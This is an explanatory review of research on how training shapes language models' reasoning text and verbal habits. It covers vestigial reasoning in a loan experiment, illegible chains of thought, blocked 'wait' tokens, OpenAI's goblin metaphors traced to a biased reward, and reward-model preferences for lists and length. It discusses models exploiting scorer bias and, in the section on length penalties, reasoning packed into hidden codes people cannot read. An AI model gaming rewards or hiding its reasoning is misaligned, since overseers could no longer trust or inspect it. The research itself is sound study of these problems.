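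At Biddulph's request, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation immediately, without reasoning first. It followed the rule in 73.6% of cases under the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning, and in 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the model could usually follow the rule without the reasoning.

Biddulph attributes the drop from 99.5% to unfamiliarity, one of two possible explanations. The model had always written its reasoning first in training, so it may have learned the rule but applied it badly when it had to answer immediately. The nearly eight-point difference between the two sets of instructions supports this, since the model wrote no reasoning under either.

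Alternatively, the model may have relied partly on its reasoning. Errors rose from one in 200 to about one in five or one in four. If half of the applicants were Canadian, guessing would score 50%. A model that knew the answer in 63% of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 81%, and one that knew it in 47% would score about 74%. On those assumptions, the model could answer without its reasoning in roughly half to two thirds of cases.

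An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues also suggests that the reasoning mattered. They took 1,200 answers whose reasoning never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning and asked the model for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the reasoning even when that reasoning conflicted with the rule. But, as one commenter noted, some of the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "likely to repay the loan on time", which almost dictates the recommendation. Another commenter suggested that the model decides before it writes and then uses the text as a convenient record of its decision.

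Arditi also deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Only about 37% of recommendations then stayed the same, so in most cases the model returned to the rule once it could write more of its own reasoning. The results are compatible because the written reasoning can determine the recommendation when it is present, and the model can often reach the same recommendation without it. Training added the slant towards one verdict, but the instructions asked for the reasoning itself, so the reasoning as a whole is not a ritual.

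### Which reasons the model came to give

Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other rules, based on attributes such as education, gender and net income. For each rule, they measured how strongly the untrained model's use of the attribute in its reasoning correlated with a correct recommendation. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative.

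Biddulph illustrates this with two opposite hidden rules for approving applicants. An untrained model that discusses an applicant's income will usually favour people who earn more than they spend. If the rule is to approve those people, discussing income goes with correct answers, so training strengthens it. If the rule is to approve only people who spend more than they earn, discussing income goes with wrong answers. The model then does better when it plays down income or discusses something else, such as a master's degree, so training strengthens those distractions.

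The distractions are by-products of correct recommendations. This result is the most direct evidence here that whole-answer reward can strengthen unhelpful text, but it is preliminary because the changes were small and Arditi and colleagues relied on another language model to judge which reasons the text gave. Under the rule that favoured overspending, the trained model's reasoning text still described income as important but treated it inconsistently, which the judge could not detect.

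### Charging for length

A commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if developers rewarded only results and also pushed hard for shorter text. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it. Even a small penalty can do this, because useless text earns no reward to offset it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every 100 tokens subtract 0.01. The loan reasoning runs to about 300 tokens, so the penalty would be 0.03, and keeping the reasoning would increase the total reward only if it raised accuracy by more than three percentage points. The penalty would therefore also remove reasoning that raised accuracy by two points.

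Biddulph nevertheless advises against a length penalty, because it would encourage the model to pack more reasoning into fewer tokens, perhaps in a hidden code that people could not read. In the loan task, the penalty would probably eliminate the reasoning altogether, and even unused reasoning gives some idea of how the model previously made its decisions. These reasons for tolerating useless text don't contradict the commenter's prediction, which neither of them tested.

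### Reasoning that nobody can read

Reasoning text might stop making sense to people if nothing in training depends on its wording. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before giving a clear answer. Harder questions led to less readable reasoning. When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became too hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%.

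The unreadable text may therefore have been useful, but the loss does not show that the strange words themselves were needed. Cutting the reasoning short also removes any sound later steps and gives the model less text in which to work out the answer.

Much of R1's nonsense may not have come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of R1 on 100 hard science questions, using a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29.4% above 7. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%, which suggests that the company Jose used had set the model up incorrectly. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims, but still thinks the models got some use out of the illegible text.

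OpenAI's o3 may be a better example of a trained habit. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph quotes the o3 text "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and doubts that it is an efficient code, since it repeats a word. Biddulph thinks the wording drifted because nothing encouraged o3 to keep writing like a person. If so, separate training runs should drift toward different words.

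### Search records from the wrong maze

Reasoning text can also be well formed but unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search method, had explored it, and a correct path. A program can check every line of such a record, which is not possible with reasoning in ordinary prose. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with the record from a different maze.

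They then trained the models further with GRPO. The table shows how often the models found a correct path and how many of those paths came with a valid search record at the end.

| Mazes and records used in training | Correct paths before GRPO | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid records after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes, matching records | 79.9% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Branching mazes, shuffled records | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% |
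| Cave-like mazes, matching records | 56.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like mazes, shuffled records | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled records did better, although their records never described a valid search of the maze. GRPO did not correct this. In the model trained on cave-like mazes with matching records, it lowered the share of valid records from 81.1% to 43.4%, although the model found more correct paths. Training can therefore improve the answers while the reasoning gets worse, much as Biddulph's account would suggest.

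Learning to write records still helped, since a model trained on the same branching mazes without records found only 10.0% of the paths. That comparison is between models with different training, so it doesn't show that a finished model needs to write a record each time. In a smaller experiment, shuffling only some of the records lowered accuracy, and shuffling all of them brought it back to about the original level or higher. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for the records to be consistent than correct.

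*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests how reasoning text could help a model without meaning what it says. The model computes each token separately, and the text carries its progress from one computation to the next. A word might therefore store something useful that has little to do with its English meaning. In practice, the stored information is often easy to recognize. When *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reduced written calculations to numbers and symbols, performance hardly changed, so the connecting words added little to the intermediate results.

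### Blocking "wait"

Training on token scores from a teacher that has seen the solution can make a model write "wait" less often, but it also changes much else about the model. Blocking the word in an already trained model is a cleaner test of whether the model needs it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and a dozen similar words. The table gives the accuracy of three models trained by reinforcement learning, before and after the block.

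| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

The reasoning became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy rose about as often as it fell. Most of the accuracy changes on the AIME amount to less than one question. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result on MATH-500. Making such words less likely cut about 1,000 tokens per answer and barely changed accuracy, even on the hardest problems.

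The models still checked their work, however. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B originally went through essentially the same algebra five times, repeatedly adding phrases such as "let me check again". With those words blocked, it still discarded a false solution and substituted its result into both original equations. The stock phrases and most of the repetition were unnecessary on that problem, but the checking may have been necessary.

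Blocking the same words did hurt other models. Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained to reason by imitating a stronger model's text, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend on the form of the text they learned from. Perhaps the models can start a check only with the words that introduced checks in their training examples. Blocking the words also lowered scores on some tasks with images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which was trained with reinforcement learning, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one test.

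Qian, Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025). They measured how closely a model's internal state was related to the correct answer as it wrote each token. The relationship strengthened sharply at a few points, most often at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Preventing the model from writing these words significantly reduced its accuracy, while blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect.

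The disagreement may come partly from the choice of models, because five of the six that Qian and colleagues examined had learned by imitation. They also treated "So" and "Therefore" as thinking words, whereas Wang and colleagues left both available. The comparison with random tokens is fair only if the model would have used those tokens about as often as the thinking words, since blocking a rare word may never affect the model, while blocking a common connecting word forces it to choose a different word many times.

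### Stopping at the first answer

A model can still check its work in other words when certain words are blocked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead looked at everything a model writes after it first reaches an answer. Across eight models and five mathematics tests, more than 90% of these later passages confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

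Rechecking still improved accuracy, even if it looks like a ritual. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer used 30% fewer tokens but lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more mistakes. Most rechecks changed nothing, but a few corrected a mistake, and a model cannot predict which ones will.

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves for a simplified task that even a weak checker raises accuracy if its errors stay within certain limits. Suppose 85 of 100 first answers are right. If rechecking corrects four wrong answers and spoils one right answer, accuracy rises by three points. If it still corrects four but spoils five, accuracy falls by one point. Rechecking can therefore have a small net effect on accuracy even when it changes many individual answers.

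Rechecks can also be useful in training without helping much when the model answers. Kang and colleagues had two models imitate solutions that stopped at the first answer or continued through as many as six, while keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest solutions raised average accuracy by 4.05 points over training on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Perhaps the extra text showed the models more ways to approach each problem. The models also learned to write thousands more tokens of rechecking per answer. This is the kind of leftover Biddulph describes, although here it came from imitation rather than reward.

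Reinforcement learning did little to make rechecks more useful. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. Better first answers added 7.7 and 4.6 points, and later corrections added 0.1 and 0.3.

### What a removal test measures

Testing a single step can also miss its effect if an earlier step already contains the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning, made it answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. To account for repeated information, they did this once with the earlier steps intact and again with those steps altered too. About 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems had almost no effect, as did some self-checks in the models they tested.

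This test misses anything the step would have led the model to write next, because the model answers straight after the step. A step like "Let me try another way" contains no result and might have no immediate effect, but it could lead to the solution ten lines later.

Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished reasoning, and a model answering from the remaining steps kept most of its accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. They then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 examples shortened by deleting low-scoring steps. The model remained 88% accurate on held-out mathematics problems while using a third fewer tokens.

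Retraining a model with shorter reasoning helps with the problem in the loan experiment, where the model may have done worse only because answering immediately was unfamiliar. But the retraining may also teach the model to do without text it used to need. If accuracy does not fall, the task does not require the text, but the original model may still have relied on it.

A phrase can also serve as a signal even if its wording is redundant. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) merged common phrases such as "Wait, hold on" into single tokens and trained models to use them. Reasoning became 8.1% shorter on average, and accuracy clearly fell in only one of 15 comparisons, although most were too imprecise to rule out a small change. The models evidently had little need to produce these phrases word by word. They could still use the merged tokens to signal a change of direction,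 and correct solutions contained more signs of checking and recovery than wrong ones.

None of these tests can show how a habit began. A useless "wait" could have spread by chance, spread because it accompanied successful checks, or come from text the model imitated, and blocking it would have the same effect in each case. The loan experiment comes closer, because Arditi and colleagues measured which reasons correlated with success before training and then which became more common. A similar study of "wait" would need to test removing the word from copies of a model saved throughout training, to show whether it once helped and when it stopped.

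## ChatGPT's goblins and other overused words

Outside researchers can rarely find out how a chat model's habit began, because they see the finished model but not the scores used to train it. OpenAI had those scores for its own models, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a growing number of goblin metaphors to a reward for playful writing. Other habits, such as the word "delve", bulleted lists and long answers, are more familiar but harder to trace. Researchers have studied them by comparing what people prefer, what reward models score highly and what the training data contains.

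### Tracing the goblins to a reward

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers than before the launch, and "gremlin" was 52% more common. Nobody was alarmed, because both words were still rare.

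With GPT-5.4, the increase was large enough for employees and users to notice. OpenAI looked again and found that most of the creature mentions came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. When a user chose Nerdy, the model received a system prompt, or instructions given before the conversation, to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions should have been spread more evenly if the models had merely picked up a fashion from the internet.

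Goblins became more common with each release, which instructions to be playful don't explain, although they naturally lead a model to use more whimsical words. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures.

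If the words had no connection with the reward, outputs containing them should have scored higher in only about half of the datasets, so chance pairing is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which is scorer bias. OpenAI does not describe a reward given word by word, so the case is not evidence that denser reward produces such habits.

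The audit does not fully rule out that the goblins were a by-product of rewarding playfulness. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so a scorer that responded only to playfulness would also have given them higher marks on average. OpenAI does not report scoring the same answers without the creature words, which would show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or only the playfulness that came with them. Nor does it say how large the difference in scores was, or why the reward favoured creatures. The model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate. Chance may have partly determined which creatures the model overused, even if the reward favoured creatures in general.

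### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins increased in responses with the prompt, they also increased in responses without it, by nearly the same proportion.

We would expect equal proportions if training changed something that both settings share. Suppose it adds 1.14 to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin, whatever the prompt. A rate of 2% under the Nerdy prompt then rises to 6%, and a rate of 0.03% elsewhere rises to about 0.09%. Both roughly triple, but only the first increase would be easy to notice in a handful of conversations.

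Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated when a habit spreads in this way. They trained small models to imitate answers that always mentioned a goblin, with the same system prompt before every example, and then tested them under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. The habit spread much less after training under a character prompt. Across three such prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others.

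To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues suppose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when given no other role, which influences its answers under every prompt. Training in a setting close to the default would change this persona, so the habit would spread. To test this, they measured, before training, how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, the prompts that moved it further tended to confine the habit better, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in a Llama model.

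This makes OpenAI's result more puzzling, because one of the character prompts was almost word for word the first line of the Nerdy prompt, yet goblin mentions stayed mostly confined to answers under that prompt. But ChatGPT's models go through many rounds of training, and Zhao and colleagues found that earlier rounds affect how far the habit spreads. When they first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under a character prompt, it mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under that prompt and 68.0% elsewhere. The first round alone had produced 46.4% elsewhere, so the second round added more than 20 points. Without the first round, training under a character prompt had added almost nothing elsewhere.

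The second habit can differ from the first. After goblin training without a system prompt, the researchers taught models to praise a user's arithmetic under a character prompt. The gap between how often the models endorsed wrong sums under that prompt and under others shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. However, all of these models learned by imitating examples, and a reward that slightly favours a word may spread it differently.

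A system prompt can control when a habit appears, as a coloured light did for some of the pigeons, but a reward given under one prompt may also change the model's behaviour under others.

### Answers reused as training data

Developers often train later models on answers from earlier ones, either as examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or in comparisons between better and worse answers. OpenAI suspects that this helped to entrench the model's use of "goblin". The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained the word, so the model used the word more often. Some of those answers then became fine-tuning examples, which made the word more likely still. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, it found many with "goblin" or "gremlin".

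Training a model on its own answers should make a word more common only if answers containing that word are more likely to be chosen for training. If 2% of a model's answers mention goblins and the developer trains it on a random sample of all its answers, it learns to mention goblins about 2% of the time. If answers that mention goblins are instead 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, each round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.5, and five rounds raise the rate from 2% to about 13%.

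Reusing a model's answers as training examples can also carry a word into new settings. For example, if 20% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of all other answers mentioned goblins, the word would appear in about 1.1% of a training set in which one answer in 20 came from Nerdy. If the developer left out the Nerdy prompt, a model that imitated this set would mention goblins at that rate with no special prompt, 11 times as often as before. OpenAI doesn't say how it selected its examples or whether it kept the prompts with them. Either way, once the word is in the examples, the model can learn it without the original reward.

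OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered answers with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality. We can't tell how much of this came from reused answers, because the faulty reward may still have been part of GPT-5.5's training.

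According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI's post includes a command for removing the instruction.

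An instruction like this works against a trained tendency without removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the model without this training accepted none.

Changing the training worked better. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the model answers when there is no system prompt. Qwen3-4B still learned to mention goblins in 61.0% of answers under "You are a helpful assistant", but the penalty cut its average under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. This would have suited a developer who wanted goblins in only one personality. However, the developer would need to know which prompt the habit belongs to, and the penalty would not have corrected the Nerdy reward itself.

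### "Delve", "nuanced" and "furthermore"

After ChatGPT's release, "delve" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, 2024) identified 21 words whose rise probably came from language models, and found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data explained it. The remaining candidate was training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. But when 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the 21 words, they seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

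Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the hypothesis on a wider set of words in two steps. They first gave the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2 and had each version write the rest. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been trained on example conversations and human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained-only version's text and 51.4 times in the other's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The version with further training used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained-only version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the abstracts' human writers had.

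They then checked whether people like such words. A model wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract, and Juzek and Ward chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people in Africa and Southeast Asia, since technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. The raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. (Juzek and Ward had left out any version containing the best-known words, so this result does not cover "delve".)

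A preference of 52.4% seems far too small to produce such large increases, but training can amplify it. Preference training normally penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

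Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. The usual way of turning preferences into rewards sets the difference in reward between two answers equal to the log-odds of choosing one over the other. For a preference of 52.4% to 47.6%, the difference is about 0.096. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the favoured version over the other by 2.6. With β = 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues used in an experiment of their own, it multiplies them by about 120.

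Training rarely reaches this optimum, and the 52.4% applies to abstracts that differed in many words, so the calculation can't predict how common any one word will be. But it does show that training can make a word much more common even if raters don't feel strongly about it or even notice it.

"Nuanced" had the largest increase but does not fit this account well. In pairs where the wordier version contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and want more data. They suggest that the word stood out and put raters off, as "delve" seemed to. If raters liked "nuanced" before it became a sign of machine-written text, an experiment run today can't measure the preference that trained the model.

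Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They measured the share of 50-word passages containing each word in text by people, pretrained models and fully trained models. To estimate what the later training added, they calculated how much more often the final model used a word than people did, and than the pretrained model did. They took the smaller difference and subtracted any amount by which the pretrained model already exceeded people. For example, if people use a word in 10% of passages, the pretrained model in 12% and the final model in 20%, the smaller difference is 8 points, and subtracting the pretrained model's 2-point excess leaves 6.

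The later training accounts for the overuse of some words but not others. The final models used "furthermore" in 7.7 percentage points more passages than people did, and 7.5 of those points came from the later training. For "crucial", the later training accounted for 5.2 of 5.3 points. But the pretrained models already overused "suggest" by 9.6 points, compared with 9.3 in the final models, so the later training cannot be the source. Overall, the later training brought word use closer to that of people in five of the six families. For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alone, it moved word use further away in four of them.

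The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the earlier imitation of example conversations, because the final models had been through both. Juzek and Ward note that imitation is not known to cause overused words, but the goblins in GPT-5.5's examples are a reason to be less sure of that. Pretraining text could also explain some punctuation habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models overuse em dashes because so much of their training text is in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. On this account, the dash is what remains of that structure when models write ordinary prose.

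### Lists, bold type and long answers

By 2024, researchers had found that the longer answer won more often in common preference datasets. This could mean that people like long answers or that long answers are usually more complete. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, or to use a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They also rewrote the originals, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both sides of the comparison.

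They showed 100 such pairs for each feature to people, to four reward models trained to predict which answer people would prefer, and to three general language models acting as judges. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People made similar choices about lists, where the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only 12.6% of pairs, but the two disagreed much more often about length. Averaged over five features, which also included jargon, flattery and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs.

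To see where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, human raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Training had apparently amplified these weak patterns. In the rewritten pairs, a reward model tended to give higher scores to answers with more of the five features (an average correlation of +0.36), while people tended slightly to reject them (−0.12).

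*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows how little biased data this takes. The researchers started with a clean set of comparisons and added pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one only in formatting. The difference was bold type in 0.7% of the training pairs and lists in 1.4%. A standard reward model trained on this mixture preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time.

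Such a small share can have such a large effect because the two answers in each of those pairs have the same wording and differ only in bold type. The only way to predict the "right" choice is to give bold type a higher score, and every one of those pairs reinforces that. If the rest of the data shows no consistent preference for or against bold type, little offsets the effect.

This also suggests that developers should inspect preference data before they train on it, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes. Ai2 (2026), which develops the open OLMo models, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire did this with the data for Olmo 3. Goodfire predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run and traced some of them to individual comparisons. One cluster of comparisons had made the model more willing to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish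 in a pond, which developers would be unlikely to test for. This case also shows that a few examples can produce a very specific habit without separate rewards within an answer.

Newer evidence suggests that reward models don't always favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares short and padded answers to mathematics questions, where a long answer can still be correct. An older reward model gave the padded answers higher scores. Some of the best recent ones gave them lower scores, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias. A model trained on those scores could learn to leave out useful explanation.

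### When raters like the habit

A developer could argue that raters like these features, so a model that uses them is doing what it was trained to do. This argument is strong for lists. People preferred them in the original data and again when the rewritten answers were otherwise nearly the same. The reward models had learned a real human preference, so it would be wrong to call lists a spurious habit. The argument is weaker for favoured words, since 52.4% is barely a preference.

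But training can exaggerate a preference that people really have. Suppose a list improves the answers to 65.5% of questions and makes the rest worse, but the reward model has learned only that lists are better on average. The language model then gets the most reward by always using a list, which makes more than a third of its answers worse.

Raters also see one pair of answers at a time, while a regular user may see the same phrase hundreds of times. OpenAI makes this point about its goblins, saying that a single one could be "harmless, even charming". A reward that scores each answer separately can't take into account that the model used the same joke in its last ten conversations. To discourage this repetition, a developer would have to compare answers to many prompts and penalise what they have in common.

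The raters may not share the users' tastes either. Juzek and Ward point out that most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North, while many raters live elsewhere and tend to be young. Some people have speculated that the overused words are more common in the raters' varieties of English, but nobody has confirmed this. Alternatively, raters may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. In that case the preference comes from the rating task, and the same people might not want those words in answers to their own questions. Juzek and colleagues leave open whether overused words are a failure of training, since the models may match the raters' preferences quite well.

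Whether such a word counts as a ritual therefore depends on what the designers meant to reward. The training worked if they wanted whatever the raters chose, but if they were using raters as a convenient measure of clarity and accuracy, the favoured word is the result of scorer bias from the human raters.

### A correction and its side effects

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by adding comparisons to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had a language model rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They still marked the original winner as better, so the added data contained many examples in which the longer, vaguer or more technical answer lost. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

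Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new examples taught the reward models to score lists lower, even though their original preference had matched people's.

Improving a reward model's scores also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will write better. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended. But it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred in runs without the length penalty. They argue that the penalty shifted the training pressure from one feature the reward model favoured to another.

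A review of 30 published methods for correcting such biases found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. The problem is that researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training leads the language model to write answers unlike those. The same gap between test answers and training answers appeared in the rewording tests on step scorers in *Reward Under Attack*.

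The choice of test answers can hide an overcorrection too. For one of its tests, *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. This is a good way to catch a reward model that favours length, but a model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward in training or to pick the best of many answers, with at least two different starting models. The developer can then measure length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers and check whether they are still correct.
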